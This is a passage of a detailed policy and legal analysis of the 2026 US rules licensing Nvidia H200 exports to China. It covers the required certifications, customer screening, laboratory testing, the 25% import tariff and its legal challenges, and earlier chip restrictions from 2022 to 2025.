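| ByteDance takes its own H200s to its mainland data centre for the same work | Same user and use, so not a transfer | None, unless the original licence limits the location |
| A distributor delivers H200s to the mainland buyer named in the licence | Part of the licensed sale | None, if the delivery follows the licence's terms |
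| ByteDance sells its H200s to another mainland company | In-country transfer | New licence, with a presumption of denial |
| ByteDance sends its H200s to its data centre in Malaysia | Re-export | New licence, with a presumption of denial |

The first case is the least certain. Applicants had to describe the physical security of the company receiving the chips, so BIS may have approved a particular building as well as a particular buyer. If so, ByteDance would have needed BIS's agreement before moving the chips, even within Hong Kong.

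Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland, and Chinese regulators told companies they could ship them to Hong Kong and use them there, according to Now Finance's summary of the Financial Times report. The January 2026 rule did not require buyers to keep their chips in Hong Kong.

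## What had to be certified and how it was checked

To get case-by-case review for the H200, an exporter had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nine sets of information and assurances. The January 2026 rule lists them as items (i) to (ix) of paragraph (dd), in supplement no. 2 to part 748 of the export regulations. The exporter was responsible for all nine, although Nvidia could get several only from its Chinese customers. In the table, "buyer" means the ultimate consignee, or final recipient.

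| Item | What the exporter had to provide | Main source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Units shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, five performance figures, and an explanation of any changes in specifications | Exporter |
| (ii) | Certification, with supporting data, that exports would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity | Exporter |
| (iii) | Evidence that exports stayed within the 50% limit | Exporter |
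| (iv) | Confirmation that no barred or military user would receive the chips or reach them remotely | Exporter and buyer |
| (v) | Description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures | Buyer |
| (vi) | List of remote users with links to eight countries and territories | Buyer or another party to the sale |
| (vii) | Verification of three limits on companies that rent out the chips | Buyer |
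| (viii) | Description of the buyer's physical security | Buyer |
| (ix) | Confirmation that an independent laboratory would review every shipment, with the laboratory's name and address | Exporter |

The exporter had to submit the figures in item (i) with the application. It could either include the full certification as well or promise to file it before export, using BIS's online licensing system, SNAP-R. BIS could therefore approve a sale before it had the full certification. An application with neither the certification nor the promise faced a presumption of denial.

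The exporter had to provide data on supply and evidence of compliance with the 50% limit. It only had to "confirm" that there would be no military use, and a description of the buyer's security was enough. The rule therefore required stronger proof of matters Nvidia could document from its own records than of what would happen in China.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned exporters in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* about the cost of collecting this information and the risk of certifying it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a violation can bring a civil fine of twice the value of the sale, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS estimated that the 100 or so additional applications a year would take 17 minutes each, or 28.3 hours in total, which is hardly enough time to collect customer lists from a Chinese cloud company.

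### Supply to American customers

Under item (ii), the exporter certified that it would not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. The promise covered all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia would have had to hold back H200s for Tencent if shipping them delayed Blackwell chips for a data centre in Texas. Because new American orders counted, the promise continued to bind Nvidia after BIS granted the licence.

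The exporter also had to certify that production for China would not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users. This is harder to establish. Making new H200s could displace Blackwell chips, because TSMC makes both with closely related processes, but selling H200s already in stock could not. The clause also protects American users of other companies' chips, such as AMD's, which TSMC also makes. Nvidia can't easily know what TSMC would have made for a competitor.

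The capacity clause mentions only foundries, the factories that make processors to order. An H200 also needs fast memory from other manufacturers. Using scarce memory for Chinese orders would break Nvidia's certification only if it made one of Nvidia's American customers wait longer.

BIS did not specify what supporting data it wanted. Order books, delivery times and production schedules would be the obvious choice. BIS can check these without help from anyone in China, and an American customer whose order arrives late has a reason to complain.

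### Barred and military uses

Item (iv) excludes the military users, weapons programmes and Entity List companies described earlier, whether they receive the chips or use them over a network. Checking a name against the Entity List takes minutes, but finding out whether an unlisted company works for the Chinese military can take a long investigation, because the regulations define a military end user broadly. The definition covers the armed forces, the national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose activities are intended to support military uses, which could include a university laboratory or a software company.

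The rule does not require the exporter to attach evidence to this confirmation. In practice Nvidia had to rely on public records, its own knowledge of the customer and whatever the customer would promise. An application without the confirmation faced a presumption of denial, like any other incomplete application. BIS could refuse the application outright if it found that the confirmation was wrong.

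### The buyer's security

Three of the items concern how the buyer would control access to its chips. The exporter had to obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and pass it to BIS, describe the physical security at the site, and list certain remote users. The rule's introduction calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the binding text does not use that word. It sets no minimum standard, such as requiring the buyer to check who owns a customer or what the customer is working on, so BIS had to judge each description for itself.

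Physical security, such as guards, locked server rooms and entry records, can stop someone from carrying chips away, but it does little about remote access. Suppose a Chinese cloud company has 800 licensed H200s and rents 64 of them for a month to a small software company that it has not screened. The software company, which is working for a military research institute, logs in over the internet, uploads its data, trains a model and downloads the weights. An inspector who counted the chips the next day would still find all 800.

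The KYC procedures should have stopped the cloud company from accepting this customer. If they failed, BIS could still have noticed a suspicious name on the list of remote users in item (vi). But the rule requires only a list of "intended" users and sets no date for updating it, and the software company might not have existed when Nvidia applied for the licence.

Exporters had to include on the list any customer of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing power) that was located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in one of them. A German carmaker's office in Shanghai would belong on the list, as would a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, but a German company renting the chips from Frankfurt would not. The list would include nearly all of a Chinese cloud company's customers, since most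 of them are Chinese.

Being on the list did not disqualify a customer. BIS wanted the names so that it could look for barred ones.

If the buyer rented out computing power, item (vii) set three further limits, which the exporter had to verify, through the buyer if necessary:

- The buyer and its cloud customers had to comply with the ban on barred and military users.
- They could not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone whom the licence application had not disclosed, or without BIS's authorisation.
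- They could not give a barred party remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

In the example, the cloud company would probably have broken the limit on weights even if its customer had been an innocent games studio, because the studio was not on the list. But the wording is unclear about whether a transfer needs both disclosure and BIS's authorisation or only one of them.

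The limits on weights and algorithms cover much more than chip rental. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the rule would bar it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s without BIS's approval. The rule does not mention published weights, so BIS may not have intended that restriction.

Chatbots raise a similar problem. If ByteDance trained its chatbot Doubao on H200s, a Chinese army officer who opened the app would get remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. ByteDance could block accounts it knew belonged to the army, but it could hardly investigate every user of a mass-market app.

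None of these duties applied to chips that a foreign cloud company bought without an H200 licence and rented to Chinese customers. When BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that China had exploited the loophole for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). For most of 2026, a Chinese company therefore faced more screening to rent a licensed H200 in Beijing than to rent a stronger chip in Malaysia.

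### Laboratory tests

An independent laboratory chose a sample from each shipment and tested it in the United States. If the chips matched the exporter's description, the laboratory gave the exporter a certificate. The exporter had to file it with BIS before shipping, even if BIS had already granted the licence.

The laboratory had to have its headquarters in the United States, and no company from China or another country under a US arms embargo could control it. It could not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or profit from the sale except through its testing fees. The exporter chose the laboratory and did not need BIS's approval in advance, but BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lost access to case-by-case review until they found another.

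The laboratory had to check four figures: computing power (TPP), total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, and the amount of memory packaged with the processor. Each had to be at or below the figure in the application. If Nvidia had listed an H200's TPP as 15,832, the chip would fail if the laboratory found 16,500, even though the general limit is 21,000.

TPP is based on a chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs rarely reach, so a laboratory cannot simply run a model and time it. It can instead work out the peak from the design and the clock speed. An H200 has 528 units for matrix arithmetic, each of which performs 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. At about 1.83 billion cycles per second, and counting each step as two operations, this gives:

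528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

The laboratory can measure the clock speed and run short test programs to confirm how many units are active. The rule does not prescribe a method.

It also does not set a sample size. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 were faster than the exporter had declared, a random sample of 50 would have about a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance. If every chip were faster than declared, testing one would be enough to detect the problem.

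The test can show what kind of chip is leaving the country, but not who will use it, where or for what. BIS said in its January press release that testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule names no security feature for the laboratory to examine.

The H200 is also a standard product with well-known specifications, so an elaborate speed test adds little. The test would be more useful for a slowed version of a stronger chip, whose true speed is harder for outsiders to know. Reuters reported in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, published in The Standard, that many people saw the requirement as a way for the US government to collect its 25% charge, since it brought the chips into the United States.

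### The dispute over licence terms

A licence can contain conditions that are not in the rule. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the department usually sends a draft licence with proposed conditions to the other departments that review applications. Once they agree, it may show the conditions to the applicant, who can suggest changes. The departments must also agree to any changes.

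Nvidia's licence to supply ByteDance got stuck at this stage. The US government told Nvidia in about the third week of January 2026 that it was willing to approve the sale. One person told Reuters that in early February Nvidia had still not accepted some of the conditions, including the KYC requirement as drafted. Nvidia was also negotiating its licences to supply other Chinese companies.

Nvidia disputed part of this account, describing itself as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," a spokesperson said. The company added that KYC was important but not the issue, and that conditions had to be "commercially practical" or customers would turn to foreign suppliers.

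The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia accepted the principle of screening customers but thought its Chinese buyers would reject the details. The Standard does not describe the draft wording. The list of remote users is one possible obstacle, because a Chinese cloud company would have to reveal its customers to an American supplier and the US government. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS enforces export law as well as granting licences, so a cautious company might have worried that handing over the list would break the Chinese law.

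Nvidia and the government must have settled the terms by August, because Nvidia delivered chips to ByteDance that month. The final wording is not public. Officials may have relaxed the KYC requirement, or Nvidia and ByteDance may have accepted it as drafted.

The detailed conditions in the other licences are not public either. They could, for example, require Nvidia to report deliveries or keep the chips at a particular address.

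### Checking the buyers before approval

BIS promised to routinely confirm the "relevant elements" of the certifications, which doesn't commit it to visiting a buyer or checking every claim.

A New York Times investigation in November raised doubts about how thorough the checks were. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) reported in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the article's Turkish edition, that the US government had allowed a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers. The company was 17 months old, and its registered address in a Beijing industrial park was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), corporate records connected two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List in 2024.

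New Matrix did not respond to the Times. In September the newspaper had found an office that appeared unused at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, because Chinese companies often register at one address and work at another. Links between owners are also weaker evidence than direct control. But BIS could have discovered the empty offices and ownership links before it approved the companies, since there were few enough to check. People familiar with the approvals told the Times that about two dozen Chinese firms had permission to buy or handle H200s.

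The rule may also have left a gap, because it requires descriptions of KYC procedures and physical security only for the ultimate consignee. A company that assembles servers and passes them on is usually an intermediary, so an exporter might not have had to describe that company's premises. The ban on Entity List companies did apply to intermediaries, though not automatically to unlisted subsidiaries.

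Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House's National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure companies followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It also pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026, Times of AI reported. The penalties came before the first H200 licences, so they don't show how BIS checked these buyers. The new officers could help, but BIS did not say how many would work on chips.

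### Monitoring after delivery

Most of the checks took place before export. Afterwards, the buyer still had to screen its customers and control access to its models, but the rule did not require anyone to inspect the data centre, count the chips or send BIS regular reports. General export regulations required Nvidia to keep its records of each sale for five years. BIS can demand those records, but they would rarely show what a customer did with the chips.

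BIS can ask to visit a foreign buyer for what it calls an end-use check. In China it needs the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of penalising companies if their government prevented a check for too long, first with extra paperwork and eventually by adding them to the Entity List. It is not public whether BIS has asked to visit any H200 buyer. A visit could confirm that the chips were still there, but inspectors would also need the cloud company's usage records to find a case like that of the unscreened software company.

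The rule did not require location tracking either. Nvidia offers optional software that estimates a chip's location using network delays and data the chip reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Hong Kong messages a chip and gets an answer four milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. This would rule out Beijing and Malaysia, but the chip could be in Hong Kong or across the border in Shenzhen. The method also cannot identify who is using the chip.

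Andreas Schilling reported in *KI-Chip-Exporte* that in autumn 2026 Nvidia planned to control more closely where its chips are used and who accesses them through the cloud. It is unclear whether these controls would have applied to H200s already in China.

Critics had expected these weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned in February that the H200 requirements would be hard to audit and enforce once the chips were in China. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, objected that BIS had not explained how it could check Chinese customers' claims or what it would do if they were false.

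In Nvidia's main reply, its spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology", and noted that China had strictly limited imports of the H200. The Chinese military may well prefer domestic chips for weapons and other systems that have to work in a war. But it has less reason to avoid renting an H200 for a few weeks to train a model, since it could keep the weights even if the United States later cut off the supply of chips.

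In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's chip exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

BIS did not need to write new penalties into the rule, because it can already revoke a licence, fine a company or add it to the Entity List. The forum post's complaint about punishment is therefore only partly right. The threat of losing access to American technology would be serious for a buyer such as Tencent. But BIS would first have to find out about the violation, and it has no practical way to take back chips already in a Chinese data centre.

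## The 25% charge and the route through the United States

The US government charged for the H200 sales to China through an import tariff. Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States before exporting them to China, and it owed a tariff of 25% of their declared value when they arrived. Trump had promised the government a share of Nvidia's sales, but a direct claim on those sales would have been hard to defend in court because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export-control law forbids fees for licences.

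### The 15% deal for the H20

Trump first demanded a share of the revenue in August 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, its weaker chip for China. Nvidia was to give the government 15%, and AMD was to do the same for a similar chip, the MI308. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) reports that Trump wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something".

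The government never put this arrangement into legal form. That August, Fortune (2025) described it as "still theoretical" and said the Commerce Department was working out the details. Later that month, according to Capital Brief, Nvidia told investors that no published rule codified the requirement and that the arrangement could expose the company to lawsuits. Some Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them.

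Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath on 2 December 2026 that he had refused the demand for 15% of H20 sales because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (News Made Clear, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales*). Nvidia paid nothing, according to the summary of the transcript in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026). This is the company's own account, but it fits what Nvidia told investors in 2025.

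### How the promise became a tariff

When Trump announced the H200 deal in December 2025, he did not say what the 25% would be a percentage of. The White House then explained that the government would collect its share as a tariff when the chips arrived in the United States from Taiwan for a security review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration devised the tariff after Teter warned that handing over profits directly had no legal basis, according to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026).

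Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11002, and it took effect the next day, together with the BIS rule. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Secretary had been investigating semiconductors since April 2025 and reported on 22 December, two weeks after Trump announced the 25% charge. He found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. He recommended an immediate tariff on a "very narrow category" of chips and broader tariffs later, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

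A chip falls into this category if both its computing power and its memory bandwidth lie within one of two ranges:

| Total processing performance (TPP) | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,918 and 6,000) |

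The government evidently set the ranges to fit these two chips. The BIS rule sets only upper limits, so some chips could qualify for case-by-case review without owing the tariff. Half a B200 is one example, because its TPP lies between the two ranges.

The tariff also covers products that contain such a chip. On a plain reading, the tariff on a server with eight H200s would be 25% of the value of the whole machine, including its ordinary processors and power supplies.

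Most chips that stay in the United States are exempt. The proclamation exempts chips for large data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. An H200 for Tencent's data centre qualifies for none of the listed exemptions.

The exemption for data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established American cloud company importing H200s for a 20-megawatt site might therefore owe the tariff unless another exemption applied.

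Ferreira wrote in *Trump introduces 25% tariff on export of chips* that the tariff would also raise the cost of data centres in Europe and India. But Nvidia can ship H200s there directly from Taiwan, so those buyers would pay the tariff only if the chips passed through the United States.

### From Taiwan to Tencent

Suppose Tencent orders an H200:

1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence that names Tencent as the buyer.
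2. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and Nvidia's suppliers combine it with memory.
3. The chip enters the United States. Nvidia, as the importer, declares its value to customs and pays the 25% tariff.
4. An independent laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, and Nvidia files the certificate with BIS.
5. Nvidia exports the chip to Tencent.

US customs law normally lets a company that exports imported goods reclaim up to 99% of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out. Otherwise the government would have had to return almost all of the money when the chips were exported.

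Nvidia had to send all the chips bound for China through the United States, because only exports from there qualified for case-by-case review. A direct shipment from Taiwan would have been a re-export or an export from abroad, and Covington noted that both still faced a presumption of denial. The laboratory test also had to take place in the United States, but that requirement alone might have required Nvidia to send only the sampled chips there.

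*Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026), by the law firm Pillsbury, identifies a possible way around the tariff. Companies can import goods for testing without paying duty if they post a bond and export the goods within a set period. The proclamation's annex appears to leave this option open. However, it is meant for goods that are not imported for sale, and customs could argue that chips already promised to Tencent do not qualify. BIS could also refuse Nvidia's next licence if the company tried this.

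### How much the government received, and from whom

According to Ferreira, Trump spoke of "making 25% of the sale of those chips". A 25% tariff produces that amount only if the value declared to customs equals the sale price. Customs normally starts from the price paid when the goods were sold for export to the United States, but Tencent buys its chips for delivery to China, so the relevant sale could be an earlier one, such as a sale between two Nvidia companies or between a manufacturer and Nvidia.

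Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200, so the figures here are hypothetical. If Tencent paid $30,000 for a chip, the government would receive:

| Declared value | What the value might represent | Tariff | Share of the $30,000 sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Tencent's price | $7,500 | 25% |
| $20,000 | Price between two Nvidia companies | $5,000 | 17% |
| $8,000 | Price Nvidia pays its manufacturers | $2,000 | 7% |

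Customs can reject a price between related companies if their relationship distorted it. The values Nvidia declared are not public. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales for the quarter ending in October. 25% of that would be $600 million, but the tariff could have raised much less.

The importer pays the tariff but can try to recover it from the buyer. Suppose Nvidia wanted to keep $30,000 per chip after the charge. If the government took a quarter of the sale price, Nvidia would have to price the chip at $40,000. With a 25% tariff on a declared value of $20,000, it would have to price the chip at only $35,000.

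Nvidia had warned investors that it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the 15% charge on the H20, and Dong presumes the same for the H200. But Dong also expects that Chinese companies would almost certainly pay the extra amount to get the chips. Prices in mainland China support this expectation. Asking prices for servers there in October 2026 work out to more than $100,000 per H200, so a licensed buyer could probably pay the tariff and still spend less than on the open market.

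Any part of the charge that Nvidia absorbed would reduce its taxable profit, so the federal government would lose up to 21% of that amount in corporate income tax. States such as California could also lose revenue.

### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves, striking down a tax on bills of lading (the documents that accompany shipments) and twice ruling that the government could not tax insurance for exported goods. But the Court allows general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, such as a corporate income tax.

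The H200 tariff may avoid the ban because the government collects it on imports. The Congressional Research Service explains that the tariff also doesn't match exports to China exactly. Importers could owe it on some chips that stay in the United States, as with the 20-megawatt data centre. No tariff would be due on an H200 made in the United States and sold to China.

Dong replies that the H200s enter the United States only because the government requires it, and that nearly all the chips that stay there are exempt from the tariff. The Supreme Court has said that how a tax works in practice matters more than what it is called. This is a serious problem for the government, because a few taxed chips in small American data centres would hardly change the tariff's main effect.

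Routing the chips through the United States also strengthens the critics' case. The Export Clause might not protect an H20 that Nvidia ships straight from Taiwan to China, because the chip never passes through an American state. An H200 that goes through a laboratory in Texas on its way to Tencent is more clearly an export from a state.

Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offered a different defence when Trump announced the H20 deal. He told Reason (2025) that the clause restricts Congress, whereas this charge came from the president. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Packard acknowledged that the deal raised serious questions about the separation of powers. He also cited *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), in which the Supreme Court upheld an income tax on an exporter. That tax covered the company's whole net income, while the H20 charge would have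 applied only to certain sales to China.

The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but the fee must roughly match their use of those services. A tariff based on value is hard to defend as such a fee, because reviewing a licence for 10,000 chips does not cost BIS ten times as much as reviewing one for 1,000.

### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an export licence application, at any stage from filing to decision. Supporters of the tariff can answer that customs collects it under a different law and that it applies to imports whether or not the importer has applied for an export licence. Dong considers these differences only formal, because an exporter must pay the tariff to use the more favourable licensing policy.

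The Congressional Research Service says the words "in connection with" could cover charges under other laws. In March 2026 it found no court decision interpreting the ban, so the outcome is hard to predict. A court might give weight to the fact that the tariff and the licensing rule took effect on the same day.

### The limits of Section 232

Even if the tariff is neither an export tax nor a licence fee, the president needs Congress's permission to impose it. Congress allowed tariffs in Section 232, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that the president could use that law to charge fees on imports. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a separate law on economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs, and it contrasted that law with Section 232.

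It is less clear that this particular tariff "adjusts" imports to protect national security. The Commerce Secretary was concerned about American dependence on foreign chips. Taxing chips that stop at an American laboratory on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence, particularly when most chips for American users are exempt. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" rather than the reverse.

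Supporters could say that the tariff encourages Nvidia to make chips for China in the United States. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how courts interpret statutes may have weakened that tradition.

Teter's testimony gives critics new evidence about the tariff's purpose. Trump discussed the size of the charge with Huang and asked how different percentages would affect sales, according to Bardella's summary. Teter said the stated reason for the H200 charge was to send more money to the Treasury.

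### Who could sue

No court ruling on the tariff had been reported by early December 2026. Nvidia is the obvious company to challenge it but has little reason to, because a victory could lead the government to stop granting licences.

Anyone else would need standing, which means showing that the charge harmed them and that a court could remedy the harm. Dong argues that several groups could do this, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and American buyers who have to wait longer for chips. But the chip sales cause these harms, not the tariff, and BIS could leave the licences in place even if a court struck down the tariff. Dong responds that Trump's statements suggest the government would not have granted the licences without the payments.

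A state that lost corporate tax revenue would have a more direct complaint, but it would have to show that Nvidia absorbed the tariff instead of passing it on to Chinese buyers.

Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). They asked for company records about the payment agreements, so they could win without the court deciding whether the tariff is legal.

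## How the terms differed from the restrictions of 2022 to 2025

The January 2026 rule was the fifth major change in little more than three years to what Nvidia could sell in China. Until 2025 the US government set performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under them and so needed no licence. The government instead licensed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, one buyer at a time.

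### October 2022: computing power and connection speed

Nvidia and AMD learned of the first restrictions in late August 2022, when the US government sent them notices limiting their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule with chip thresholds that took effect two weeks later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

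A chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its computing power was 4,800 or more, on essentially the same scale as today's total processing performance (TPP).
- It could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

BIS reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial.

Connection speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. The thresholds were just below the specifications of the A100, which had been Nvidia's leading data-centre chip since 2020. The A100 has a computing power of 4,992 and connects to other Nvidia chips at 600 GB/s.

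Nvidia responded by slowing the links without reducing the computing power for AI. It introduced the A800, a version of the A100, in November 2022, and the H800, a version of the newer H100, in March 2023. Both had links of 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a software setting that buyers could reverse would not have been enough.

The slower links made training somewhat harder for Chinese developers but did not prevent it. Sending 10 GB from one chip to another takes at least 50 milliseconds on an H800 and 22 on an H100. Programmers can offset part of the delay by having the chips calculate while the data moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

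### October 2023: performance density

BIS closed this gap a year later, after learning that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped connection speed as a test, as the National Law Review (2023) noted, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. BIS also named this measure TPP and defined it more exactly, because exporters had complained that the 2022 figure could be calculated in several ways.

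The rule added a second test, performance density. This is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-flat transistors. A data-centre chip needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92 and its TPP at least 1,600.

The H800's processor has an area of 814 square millimetres:

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Its connection speed, including 128 GB/s for the standard link to the rest of the server, is 528 GB/s. The results under the two rules were therefore:

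| Rule | Test | H800 | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Computing power | 15,832 | 4,800 | Over |
| 2022 | Connection speed (GB/s) | 528 | 600 | Under, so no licence needed |
| 2023 | TPP | 15,832 | 4,800 | Over, so licence needed |
| 2023 | Performance density | 19.4 | 5.92 | Over, so licence needed |

The H800 would have needed a licence even without the density test. BIS added that test because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips to match a restricted one. For example, eight of Nvidia's L4s, which are small data-centre chips, have about as much computing power as one H800. The L4's TPP is only about 1,940, but its processor measures about 294 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.6. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to sell L4s in China after October 2023.

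BIS did not explain the figure of 5.92, but a chip with that density and a TPP of 4,800 would have an area of 811 square millimetres, close to that of the largest single processor that chip factories can make. The density test therefore limited small chips to roughly the same computing power per square millimetre as a full-sized chip at the TPP threshold.

The rule also created a middle band of data-centre chips that exporters could ship without a licence if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. A chip fell into this band if it had either:

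- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600, and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below even this band. Its processor is as large as the H800's, but much of the computing power is switched off. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9. The effective TPP limit for a processor of that size was 2,400, and the H20 is 1.3% below it.

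The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and it dropped the earlier limit on the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 faster memory than the H800 (4,000 GB/s, up from 3,350) and restore the full 900 GB/s connections. The H20 was much worse than the H800 for training, but it could generate text faster for a single user.

### April to August 2025: the H20 stopped and released

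Nvidia sold the H20 for more than a year with the Biden administration's approval, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. The Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China* noted that by 2025 it was the main chip the company could legally sell in China.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the requirement covered chips by memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had left Nvidia free to build these strengths into the H20. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

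Since 2022, exporters had needed a licence if they knew that a chip was going into a supercomputer. The definition of a supercomputer included any system that could perform 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 performs about 44 trillion, so around 4,500 of them in that space would qualify. A policy group quoted in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* said that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility "very likely in breach" of this restriction. After April 2025, every H20 for China needed a licence, whether or not Nvidia knew it was going into a supercomputer.

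Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs (Correct)* (2025) described the H20 as barred. Nvidia could still apply for licences, but the government had published no criteria for approval, and nobody outside it knew whether it would grant any. The government also allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, and Nvidia had no market for the H20 outside China.

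This cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in charges, as Nvidia (2025) reported on 28 May. Many headlines used a higher figure from the company's April filing, in which it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion. The actual charge was lower because Nvidia reused some materials. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, also gives $4.5 billion.

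The $4.5 billion covered unsold H20s and commitments to suppliers, not lost sales. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. The first licences followed in August, along with Trump's demand for 15% of the revenue. The licences allowed Nvidia to ship "certain H20 products to certain China-based customers", according to its annual report. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under the licences, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the last quarter in which it could sell the chip without a licence.

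### The stages compared

| Stage | Strongest Nvidia data-centre chip allowed | Review policy | Named buyers | Quantity limit | Testing | Payment to the government |
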